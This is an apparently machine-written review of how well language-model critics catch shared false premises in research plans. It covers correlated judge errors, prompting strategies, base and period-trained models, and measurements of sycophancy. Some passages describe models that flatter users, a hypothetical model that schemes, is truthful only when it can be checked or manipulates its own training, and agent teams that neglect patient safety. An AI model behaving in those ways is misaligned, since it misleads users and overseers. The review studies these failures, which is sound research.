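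Changing the model seems to make a panel's opinions more independent than rewording the prompt does. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a panel of 21 judges, some of which differed only in their prompts, that checked labels for online shopping data. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different ones, and the whole panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

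Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reworded the instructions for a panel of nine models, reversed the order of the possible answers, and made the models' output more random. The panel's effective number of votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. These were modest changes to a simple classification task, and Kohli did not try larger ones, such as assigning each model a different persona.

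### Asking models from different companies

The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined more than 350 models. It used 349 models' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to about 14,000 questions on another, Helm. It also had 20 models rate how well the CV matched the job description in 1,800 pairings.

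On the multiple-choice questions, they looked only at cases where both models in a pair were wrong, so that two good models would not seem alike just for knowing the right answers. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked wrong options at random. On the other leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this excess arises because certain wrong answers are tempting to anyone, which the random baseline does not account for.

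Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but only by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on Helm, after accounting for other features. More accurate models had more similar errors even when their makers and designs differed, so a researcher who picks the best available critics for a panel may also be picking the ones least independent of each other.

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority's label as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When the judges instead chose the better of two answers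 to a request, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent judges.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9% of the time. Shared difficulty explains little of this overlap, since the average correlation between judges' errors fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs on which people had disagreed to a similar degree.

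Drawing judges from more companies did not make the panel more independent. The three most similar pairs of judges all came from different companies, and a panel made up of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth only 1.93 independent opinions.

Forecasting gives the highest correlations. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training, the average correlation was 0.78, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent opinions.

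This figure probably overstates how far the models share biases. Two sensible forecasters who both gave every event a 50% chance would have identical errors, because the same outcomes would surprise them both. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but these come from other research. The three models are also old.

Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT's release, the forecasting community tended to err in the same subject areas as the models later did. Spiro takes this as a sign that the models learned human biases from their training text. The correlation was 0.87, but it rests on only five subject areas, so it is suggestive at best.

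Models from different companies overlap partly because switching suppliers changes only some of what shapes a model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists what two AI systems can have in common, including their training text, the model they descend from, their later training, and the tools and prompts around them. A model from another company has different later training and often descends from a different model, but it usually shares much of the training text, where a field's shared assumptions are most likely to enter.

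### Which differences reduce shared errors

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether the way two models write predicts how often they fail together. They collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared the answers in two ways. The first was by meaning. The second used a file-compression program, which saves space by finding repeated patterns, so that two texts with many patterns in common take up less space when compressed together. If C is the compressed size of a text and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

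distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Tieman and Markou then removed the part of this distance predictable from scrambled versions of the same texts. The remainder reflects the order of the characters rather than which characters a model tends to use.

They compared both measures with the models' shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. To account for wrong options that many models choose, they estimated each pair's expected agreement from the other 36 models' answers. Pairs that differed more on the compression measure shared fewer errors, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and difference in meaning. The relationship had the same direction on all ten benchmarks but was statistically clear on only four. Difference in meaning alone barely predicted shared errors.

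The effect is modest, and even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected. Two critics may raise objections to a plan that seem to be about different things and still miss the same premise, so a researcher can't judge a panel's independence by reading its output.

Testing models on questions with known answers is a more direct way to choose them. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models answer the same kinds of question as Kohli's panel. Even this large panel was worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes. The count depends on the aim. When the aim was to reproduce how often people chose each label, rather than to match the majority, the panel was as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people.

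They also tried to improve small panels by starting with the five or seven most accurate models and replacing at most two. This raised a measure of the variety in the panel's errors by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The strongest models evidently duplicated each other so much that a weaker model could contribute more than another strong one.

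Variety can also be harmful. When Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models, the majority vote was on average less accurate than the group's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. If the panel pools objections instead of voting, a weak critic can't suppress another critic's good point, but it can still add false alarms.

### When every critic is wrong

All these measurements come from tasks with an agreed answer, but there is no agreed list of the assumptions in a research plan. The assumptions that critics miss could be less correlated, because critics can raise many different objections, or more correlated, because their training text leaves out the same things.

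The correlations between pairs of critics, even if known exactly, do not determine how often the whole panel fails. For example, three critics might each miss half of the false premises in a set of plans, with a correlation of zero between every pair. If they are fully independent, all three miss the same premise one time in eight. But if on every premise either exactly one critic fails or all three do, and the four possible patterns are equally common, all three fail together on one premise in four. Each critic still misses half of the premises, and any two still miss the same one a quarter of the time, as independent critics would. If instead either none or exactly two fail, again with four equally common patterns, the correlations are still zero but the three never all fail together.

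Chen proved that pairwise correlations can't determine how often three or more models all fail together, and also measured that rate. All 67 models in the pool were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small count, but Chen found a similar excess in programming problems.

The models were more likely to all fail on the same question when they had no options to choose from. Chen took 79 difficult multiple-choice science questions, each of which at least one model had answered correctly, and asked them again without the options. This time, every model was wrong on ten of them. This is partly because free answers are harder, and partly because at least one model in a large pool will usually guess right among a few options. A critic looking for an unstated premise has no list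 of options either, so the rate of joint failure in that task is probably closer to the free-answer result.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores, including how much the judges disagree, are not enough to detect an error they all share. If five critics each rate a plan 8 out of 10, the plan may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5, with all five critics overrating it by 3. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as an experiment, or an assumption about how the judges' errors arise.

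### Ten papers that rest on one theory

Critics can also make overlapping errors because of the research they read. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) examines a future in which AI agents do much of alignment research and somebody has to combine the findings into one estimate of whether the next model is scheming. In a hypothetical example, ten papers each give evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all ten assume the persona selection model, a theory that post-training mainly selects among characters a model learned to imitate in pretraining. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong too.

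Invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the risk of scheming is 20% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers would reduce the risk to about 0.02%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory, and after reading them there is still a 20% chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, the papers provide no evidence and the risk is still 20%. The overall risk is therefore about 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, which is more than a hundred times 0.02%. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would hardly change the overall risk.

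Bowkis and colleagues trace such overlap to three sources. Agents may share weights, training data and rewards. Human reviewers share biases. The research process spreads assumptions, methods and concepts from one paper to the next. A panel drawn from several companies reduces only the first source, and not by much if the models learned from the same text.

Some overlap is easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique. It is harder to see when papers depend on one another as a group even though no two of them are correlated, which Bowkis and colleagues point out can happen, and which was true of the three critics' errors. The overlap can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had set this possibility aside would become unreliable at once.

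They base all this on the nature of alignment research and don't measure how common it is. But the example plan for making a model honest shows the danger. Its author might cite ten successful experiments in honesty training that all rely on the assumption that honesty is a stable property, and three critics might find no fault in any of them. None of these thirteen favourable opinions would test that assumption.

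### Shared errors among human reviewers

Human reviewers share errors too, as do programmers working separately. Some software engineers had hoped to make programs reliable by having separate teams write several versions and taking a majority vote. They assumed that the versions would fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* by having 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program without communicating. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

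*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with an expected 115. Many of these failures came from especially difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Critics of a research plan also all read the same document, so an unclear phrase such as "train a model to be honest" could mislead all of them.

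When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took the majority output, the average number of failures still fell from 387 to 131. A panel can therefore be useful even when its members are far from independent.

Kohli estimated that ten human labellers were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine models. This comparison favours people because the correct answer was defined as whatever most people had said, so a mistake that most people shared would not count as a human error.

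Ghanem gives a better answer to the objection. Independence belongs to a pair, and the pair that matters is the one who makes the error and the one who is supposed to catch it. Let b be the chance that the author leaves a flaw in a given kind of work, and t the chance that the reviewer misses such a flaw. Then, averaged over all kinds of work,

share of flaws that escape = average b × average t + covariance of b and t

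where the share is out of all the work, and the covariance is positive if the reviewer tends to fail where the author does.

Suppose half of an author's plans rest on premises the field has examined well, and half depend on one of the field's shared assumptions. The author leaves a false premise in 10% of the first kind and 50% of the second. A colleague misses 20% of false premises in the first kind and 80% in the second, which averages 50%. After the colleague's review, 21% of all plans still contain a false premise. An outside reviewer who misses 50% in both kinds has the same average but leaves a false premise in only 15% of plans. A reviewer who misses 80% in the first kind and 20% in the second leaves one in 9%, despite being a poor critic of the first kind.

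Human reviewers thus need different blind spots from the author's to be useful alongside a model, but they don't have to be independent of one another. A colleague with the same training as the author may share more of the author's blind spots than a model does. Ghanem expects people and models to differ more from each other than models do among themselves, since they learn in different ways. The supporting evidence is mostly about image recognition and malware, so whether this holds for criticism of research is an open question.

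Ghanem also warns that people can lose whatever independence they have if they read the machine's verdict first. The Alignment journal plans to withhold AI reports until human reviewers have submitted their own, which would protect against this.

### Letting the critics discuss the plan

The critics could also read and correct each other's work, as a committee would. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested arrangements of this kind on software and consulting tasks. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch nearly all the cases and keep costs down, but could not fully achieve both. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight others.

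The teams usually gave less weight to safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. On a news recommendation task, the gap for the same model was only 3 points. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task, but not reliably.

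The agents often kept to their own part of the job. Compared with a single agent, they were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but less of it on the news task. The most reliable remedy combined written safety requirements with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any part of it.

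These results transfer only partly to criticism of research. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, so the experiments did not test debate between different models, and the agents' failures came mostly from not taking responsibility rather than from misunderstanding. But a panel that divides up a plan could fail in the same way, with each critic checking its own portion and none examining the premise that connects them. It would be safer to have every critic read the whole plan separately and to make one person responsible for the premises the parts share.

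## Instructing the critic

After choosing the critics, a researcher has to decide what to ask them. Asking "What do you think of this plan?" tends to produce approval and the field's most common objections. Telling the critic to be harsh does surprisingly little to fix this.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, turned 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR into research proposals by removing the results, then asked 12 models whether each proposal was sound. Given a neutral request, the models approved 91.8% of the proposals reviewers had considered sound and 74.0% of the weak ones. When told to reject anything that was not clearly strong, they approved 36.2% and 19.9%. The gap between the two rates, which reflects how well the models could tell good proposals from bad, fell from 17.8 percentage points to 16.3. The harsh instruction mostly made the models reject more proposals of both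 kinds, and GPT-5.4 rejected every one. But Claude Opus 4.6's gap grew from about 25 points to 39.

The labels are imperfect because the reviewers had seen the full papers. But the models were also lenient on 327 proposals that experts judged without seeing the results, approving 64.8% of the weak ones when prompted neutrally. A researcher will probably gain more by telling the critic what to look for than how severe to be.

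### Six requests

One way to do this is to make six requests in order:

1. Write the plan as a chain of claims. Quote the passage behind each claim, and mark any claim you had to supply yourself.
2. For each link, say what must be true for it to hold and how the plan would change if that were false.
3. Suppose the team carried out the plan and it failed. Give several possible causes and the link that each one breaks.
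4. Here is the plan without its field's vocabulary. What is wrong with it?
5. Here are some papers from another discipline. What would a specialist in that discipline object to?
6. What are the best reasons to reject the question the plan tries to answer?

The early requests mostly bring out stated and admitted premises, and the later ones aim at how the field frames its problems. Experiments on related tasks give some support for listing assumptions, supplying literature and rejecting the question. The case for imagining a failure and changing the vocabulary rests on plausible argument.

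### Claims and their premises

For the example plan for making a model honest, the chain might be:

- People correctly mark the answers to checkable questions.
- Training on those marks makes the model answer checkable questions truthfully.
- A model that answers checkable questions truthfully also answers uncheckable ones truthfully.
- People can therefore rely on its answers to uncheckable questions.

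Written this way, the third claim clearly needs support. A critic that keeps the author's vocabulary might instead write that training makes the model honest and that an honest model tells the truth about everything. That chain looks complete because the word "honest" hides the doubtful step, so it helps to require that each claim describe something a person could observe. A critic may also add claims the author never made, making the chain tidier than the plan, but the quotations should reveal these additions.

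Biswas and colleagues built a review system that examined a paper's story separately. It caught far more planted story flaws than a single request did, but this only weakly supports this step because the system also differed from the single request in many other ways.

The second request applies the RAND planners' question about choices to each link. The first claim requires that the people marking answers do not share a misconception. The second requires that the model learn what is true, not just what the markers would approve. The third requires that the model be as truthful when nobody can check as when somebody can. This is the shared assumption in a form the author can examine.

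The usual failure is a long list of premises that nobody doubts, for example that the computers will keep running. A premise can come off the list if the plan would barely change if it were false, or if there is no serious reason to doubt it. Making the request several times is also worthwhile, because Dycke and Gurevych found that automated reviewers' points varied considerably between runs.

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *More Than Can Be Said*, tested a similar approach to generating ideas. Their system, InciteResearch, turns a vague research idea into a proposal. One stage lists the idea's hidden assumptions and scores each on how feasible it would be to drop and how novel the result would be. It then rebuilds the research question without the assumption whose two scores have the highest product. When they removed this stage, average novelty fell from 4.25 to 3.50 on a five-point scale, and average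 impact fell from 4.40 to 3.72.

These results are less impressive than they look, because two language models gave the scores and their instructions defined novelty partly in terms of broken assumptions. The scoring therefore rewarded the system for doing what that stage was built to do. A critic also needs a different ranking, because an assumption is not more likely to be false just because dropping it would be novel. The critic could rank premises by the chance that each is false, multiplied by the share of the plan that depends on it. A premise with a 30% chance of being false that supports the whole plan would score 0.3, while one with a 60% chance that supports a tenth of the plan would score 0.06.

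### An imagined failure

Planners call the third request a premortem. The researcher might tell the critic that two years have passed, the model has given a false answer to an uncheckable question, and people have acted on it, then ask why the plan failed. The critic might answer that the model passed every test because somebody knew the answers, and behaved differently when nobody could know. This explanation challenges the same premise as before, but an author may find a concrete event harder to dismiss than an abstract doubt. The critic also doesn't have to contradict the author, because the researcher has already said that the plan failed.

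A critic asked why a plan failed will find a cause even if the plan is sound. To see how serious this is, a researcher can make the same request about a plan known to have worked. If those explanations are just as convincing, the ones for the original plan are only hypotheses to check. The critic may also give only familiar causes, such as wrong labels, so the request asks for several that break different links in the plan.

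### The same plan in other words

In the expense-claims version of the example plan, a firm audits some of its employees' claims and trusts the rest. A critic might object that employees know which kinds of claim the auditors examine, so clean audits show only how employees behave when somebody may be looking. In terms of the original plan, the objection is that the model may be truthful only where there are signs that somebody could check. The critic can reach this objection without questioning a standard term in alignment.

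An analogy also has features that the plan lacks. For example, the critic may object that underpaid employees will cheat out of resentment, which has no obvious counterpart in model training. The researcher should discard any objection that they can't restate as a claim about the original plan.

A restatement can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving the frame in place. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave a model the title and abstract of a paper and five possible authors, four of them specialists in similar topics. The model ranked the right author first 42% of the time, compared with 11% for graduate researchers and 20% for random guessing. Gloire and Mitra attribute the model's accuracy to how researchers frame problems and choose what to work on. Swapping a few technical terms may therefore leave a plan that still reads as alignment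 research. The researcher could ask a fresh copy of the model which field the restatement comes from, and rewrite it if the copy answers correctly.

The new version should also sound as confident as the old one. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed confidently worded papers very differently from hedged versions, and neutral changes to the reviewing instructions did not remove the difference. If a restated plan sounds less certain, new objections may be a reaction to its tone.

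### Another discipline's objection

For the example plan, the researcher could supply papers from the long debate in psychology over whether honesty is a stable trait. The critic might then point out that the plan varies the subject of the questions but not circumstances such as who is asking, what is at stake, and whether anyone seems likely to check. This objection is useful because it suggests an experiment.

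LimitGen offers some indirect support, but the retrieved papers that helped models in it came from the same field, so the result doesn't show that papers from a different field would help a model question its assumptions. Retrieved papers also don't ensure that a critic is strict enough. Ho and colleagues also tested an evaluator that retrieved papers, and it was still too optimistic about weak proposals.

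A critic may credit psychology with an objection that isn't in the papers, or with one it would have raised anyway. The researcher can detect the first problem by asking for the supporting passage, and the second by repeating the request without the papers. A more serious limitation is that the researcher chooses the discipline, and someone who has never doubted that honesty is a stable property has little reason to think of psychology. It may therefore help to start by showing the critic the restated plan and asking which disciplines study the same problem under another name.

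### Rejecting the question

The example plan addresses the question "How can we make a model honest where we cannot check?" A critic might reply that "honest" refers to more than one property. It might also reply that nobody should rely on uncheckable answers, and that researchers should work on making more questions checkable. A critic given the earlier requests could easily miss the second reply, because those requests take the plan's goal for granted.

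The critic probably needs an explicit instruction to say such things, because Bao and colleagues found that models propose null hypotheses even less often than scientists do. Yu and Qiu's result also gives this instruction some support, because the stage they removed rewrites the research question.

Objections such as "The central concept is poorly defined" are easy to produce because they fit almost any plan. A researcher can test for this by applying the objection to an unrelated plan. If it fits equally well, the researcher probably learns little from it about the original plan. A better objection describes an observation that would give people a reason to drop the question, such as a model whose truthfulness changes whenever a different person asks.

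### When the plan is the user's own

A critic may go easier on a plan when the user presents it as their own, which is a form of sycophancy. In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues measured sycophancy at the UK AI Security Institute. They took 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each one as a plain statement, a belief and a conviction. Some versions used "I" and others "the user". Two language models graded the replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy.

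Questions produced almost no sycophancy, and scores for the other versions were 24 percentage points higher. Sycophancy increased with the certainty the user expressed and was higher for "I" than for "the user". The team also tried several remedies on the versions that weren't questions. In the table, lower numbers mean less sycophancy, and only the differences between them matter.

| Remedy | Estimated sycophancy |
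|---|---|
| None | 1.13 |
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Have the model rewrite the statement as a question, then answer | 0.16 |
| Have a separate model rewrite the statement as a question first | −0.55 |

Changing "I" to "the user" helped much less than telling the model not to be sycophantic. However, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agreed with wrong opinions much more often after "I believe" than after "They believe". The results may differ because "the user" is still the person the model is answering, while "they" refers to someone else. In the same 2025 experiments, the user's claimed expertise did not affect how often models agreed.

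For the example plan, these results suggest asking the critic "Does truthfulness on checkable questions carry over to uncheckable ones?" rather than telling it "I'm convinced that my honesty training will carry over." But Dubois and colleagues used everyday topics such as hobbies and health, and some of the gap may come from how they measured it, since a bare question contains no opinion to agree with.

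Research criticism may be more prone to flattery than most technical work because judging a plan's premises, like moral reasoning, often involves questions with no answer key. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave undeserved praise in 41.9% of its responses on moral reasoning, but only 1.3% on economics and 0.3% on chemistry. GPT-5.4's rate on moral reasoning was 53.9%. Most of the praise was for the user's answer or conclusion, not the user.

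The usual advice is to hide who wrote the plan, which seems to matter because it hides the plan's connection to the user, rather than the author's reputation. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models gave papers almost the same scores whether the authors' identities were prestigious, obscure or hidden, and found errors equally often. One of the four tests in Syco-bench, a benchmark for flattery and deference, directly measures whether a model favours an idea more when it is attributed to the user than to somebody else. Models' scores on this test differ substantially and are only weakly related to their scores on the other three, so a model that resists one kind of sycophancy may still show another.

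A researcher should also hide from the critic that it helped write the plan. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports that labelling research proposals as a judge's own work shifted its ratings, though not always upwards. Starting a new conversation removes this cue and also prevents a problem described in *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026). A researcher suggests a tentative premise, the model elaborates on it, and the elaboration returns in the next prompt as if the premise were established. An author who only wondered whether honesty carries over could soon have a plan that assumes it does.

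Another common remedy is to ask for both sides, preferably by having one copy of the model argue for the plan and another argue against it. Neither copy's position then depends on what the researcher seems to want to hear. This gives the researcher arguments but no verdict, because a model can write a page on each side of almost any question.

Researchers who study social sycophancy use a more revealing test. They describe a dispute to a model from one person's side, then from the other's, and count how often it absolves both. An author could similarly present the plan as their own in one conversation and as a rival's in another. If the model raises an objection only to the rival's plan, it may have left that objection out when the plan was the author's. But it may also exaggerate flaws in the rival's plan because the user seems to want the rival criticised.

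These remedies can make a critic franker but not more independent. For example, a critic that takes for granted that honesty is a stable property will have no objection to that assumption, however frank it is.

### Virtual comments

A more ambitious approach has the model write as particular people. In August 2024, the essayist Gwern Branwen discussed this idea with staff of LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the writing on alignment, and he later described it in *Virtual Comments*. A model would read a draft and write the comments that well-known forum members, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, might leave on it. The author would address the useful ones before publishing, and the comments would then disappear.

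Gwern thinks this should work better than a generic request for criticism, which in his experience produces flattery, obvious points and a recognisable chatbot style. A named writer gives the model specific concerns and a less agreeable manner to imitate. Ideally, developers would train the model on all of the forum's posts and comments along with their karma, the score each gets from readers' votes. The model would write a comment, predict its karma, and discard it if the prediction was low. If even a model can predict an objection from Yudkowsky, the author might as well address it in advance.

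In an early trial, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, showed Gwern what base models wrote when prompted for high-scoring comments. Popular comments often cite experience or data, so the models invent some. Gwern's example is a simulated version of himself replying to a new idea with "I've tried x over 100× and it never worked!" Such a comment would be valuable if true, but the model has no way to check whether anyone has tried the idea. Researchers using this method should ignore any reported experience or result until they find its source.

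The method has a more basic weakness when used to find shared assumptions, because the simulated critics come from the discourse whose assumptions are in question, and predicted karma favours comments that its readers like. The method is still useful for admitted premises and for disputes within the field, since the forum's writers disagree about a lot. But if they all assumed that honesty is a stable property, twenty simulated critics would probably assume it too.

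LessWrong readers vote on agreement separately from karma, and Gwern suggests generating comments at every combination of the two scores. The most interesting combination for this purpose might be high karma with low agreement, meaning that readers found the comment worthwhile but thought it was wrong.

### Asking a model to forget

An outsider persona is meant to do the reverse, by having the model respond as someone who has never encountered the field. The best related evidence comes from attempts to make models ignore what they know about recent events.

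In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told three models to answer as if their knowledge ended on an earlier date. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time for direct questions about facts that had changed, such as who was president, and about 70.0% of the time for words whose meanings had changed, such as "TikTok", which once meant the sound of a clock.

The success rate was only about 19.2% when later events affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model with a 2018 knowledge cutoff should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, as planned. If it answers 2021, it has used information about the pandemic, even though nobody mentioned it.

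Models trained to reason at length did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70% to 72% of the time and OpenAI's o3 48% to 53%, depending on the prompt. Better instructions can also help. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cutoff in a short sentence and then recall relevant facts with their dates before answering. On a filtered set of the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%, possibly because the reasoning brought up later events.

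Like the pandemic in this example, a shared assumption can affect an answer without anyone mentioning it. A model told to play an accountant who has never heard of alignment may stop using words such as "generalisation" but still reason as if honesty were a stable property. The cutoff studies suggest that a persona changes a model's vocabulary more reliably than its inferences.

The cutoff studies don't prove that outsider personas fail, partly because such a persona doesn't require the model to forget anything. People can argue against a premise they know well, and an accountant persona might work by bringing in accountants' knowledge of how employees behave around audits. The studies also tested facts with dates, which assumptions don't have, and the results for reasoning models suggest that newer critics may do better. A researcher can check whether a particular persona changes more than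 the wording by comparing its objections with those the same model raises without it.

A model trained only on old text never learned the later facts. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) prefer such models to personas for this reason when studying how people respond to views from the past. They used Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1930. Talkie would understand little of a plan about language models, but it could probably follow the version about expense claims. It is also much weaker than current models and less able to stay coherent through a long conversation.

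### Base models as critics

A base model has not been trained as an assistant, so the prompt does not need to override an assistant's habits. The researcher gives the model a document to continue, such as the plan followed by the heading "Referee's report, Department of Psychology", and the model writes a plausible continuation. A base model may also produce a wider range of objections, because some kinds of post-training make a model's output less varied.

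But base models can be sycophantic too. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training. The table gives the range of their scores before and after post-training.

| Type of sycophancy | Base models | Final models |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 59–78% | 43–68% |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 71–72% | 92–94% |
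| Protecting the user's self-image when giving advice | 41–53% | 74–87% |

The base models were less flattering than the final ones but gave up correct answers more often under pressure, so it seems better to have a base model write a complete referee's report than to argue with it. Yang and colleagues also found that, on average, the models were about as sycophantic after learning to imitate example answers as they were at the end of post-training. Raters' preferences may therefore contribute less to sycophancy than is usually assumed. All three models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers had to exclude the base models' incoherent answers.

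Base models are also hard to use. They don't reliably follow a series of instructions, they readily make up evidence, and leading companies generally offer only the post-trained versions of their best models. A researcher could have a base model write many referee's reports and a post-trained model sort the objections. Nik Khah and Bahreini's results somewhat support dividing the work this way, since post-training made their models' stories more predictable without clearly changing which stories the models preferred.

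## Testing whether a critic can see past the field's frame

A researcher can choose and instruct a critic carefully and still not know whether it will question anything the field takes for granted. Most tests compare answers with a key, but nobody in the field could write the key for this one, because it would have to list the assumptions that everyone in the field misses.

Testers therefore need premises whose status they know some other way. They can use premises that a field has already abandoned, write plans around a premise of their own choosing, reword a plan without changing what it assumes, or compare the critic's list with one from people outside the field. Nobody seems to have published any of these tests on alignment plans. Cooper and colleagues had experts rate critiques of AI safety arguments, but did not plant hidden premises in the arguments. The evidence comes instead from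 physics, machine learning papers, economics and software inspection.

### Past reversals

A test on past reversals gives the critic only what a field knew before it abandoned an accepted view. The tester asks the critic what that view takes for granted and checks whether the answer includes the premise that was later rejected. A critic that passed would have questioned something most experts of the time believed.

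The test also needs premises that survived, because a critic that doubted everything would score perfectly on the ones that were overturned. Physicists in 1900, for example, were wrong to assume that time is the same for every observer but right to assume that energy is conserved. A critic that questions 60% of the overturned premises and 55% of the surviving ones is hardly better than one that picks premises at random.

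The main difficulty with testing a modern model on historical disputes is that its training data includes how they ended. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small experiment in which an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters had to identify which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the accepted concepts. The test used three historical disputes and two invented ones. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the researchers replaced them. On the dispute over Shechtman's crystals, its accuracy fell from 100% to 50%. On relativity it stayed at 100%, because the algebra is recognisable even with the symbols renamed.

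The paper concludes that the model behaved as though it were recalling these episodes rather than judging them. That may be right for the crystals, but accuracy fell even further on the invented disputes, from 83% to 25%, and the model had no history of those to recall. Replacing the names probably also made the disputes harder to follow.

### Models trained on old text

A tester can avoid this problem by using a model trained only on old text, which is more reliable than telling a modern one to forget. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest of the three models in the table. The other two are TypewriterLM, from *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), and Michael Hla's GPT-1900. Luo and colleagues tested all three. The table shows how many pre-cutoff events each model's best chat version could both date and describe. It also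 shows the base version's score on the harder part of a school science test, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Training text, in words and word fragments | Earlier events recalled | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion, before 1931 | 34.5% | 35.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion, 1700–1913 | 6.2% | 27.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion, before 1900 | 5.6% | 23.9% |

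Talkie's training text includes newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases as well as books. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from one collection of books digitised from Harvard's library.

All three projects tried to keep later text out, and none entirely succeeded. Talkie can give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. TypewriterLM could describe the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to a long-running publication that the library had filed under the year its first volume appeared.

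One common check measures a model's surprise at descriptions of events from each year. If the model has a real cutoff, surprise should rise after that date. It did for these models, but *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model, shows that such a rise is weaker evidence of a cutoff than it seems. Surprise was also higher for later events in several models of older Chinese text, including one whose training collection contained the work used in the test.

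Asking directly about later events is a stricter check. Even on a lenient standard, Talkie could describe only 0.9% of events after its cutoff and TypewriterLM 0.6%. But these figures are weak evidence against leakage, because the models can recall few earlier events either. A model that retains little of its training text will also retain little of any leaked text. As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, questions about events can't detect leaked attitudes, such as later social values. That kind of leak is the most worrying for a test of assumptions.

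Post-training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's answers and trained Talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, and they acknowledge that this makes its behaviour less true to its period. Luo and colleagues limited the answers in TypewriterLM's training examples to words from the old passages they came from, plus a short list of function words. Talkie's base version or TypewriterLM is probably the better choice for a tester who cares about the cutoff.

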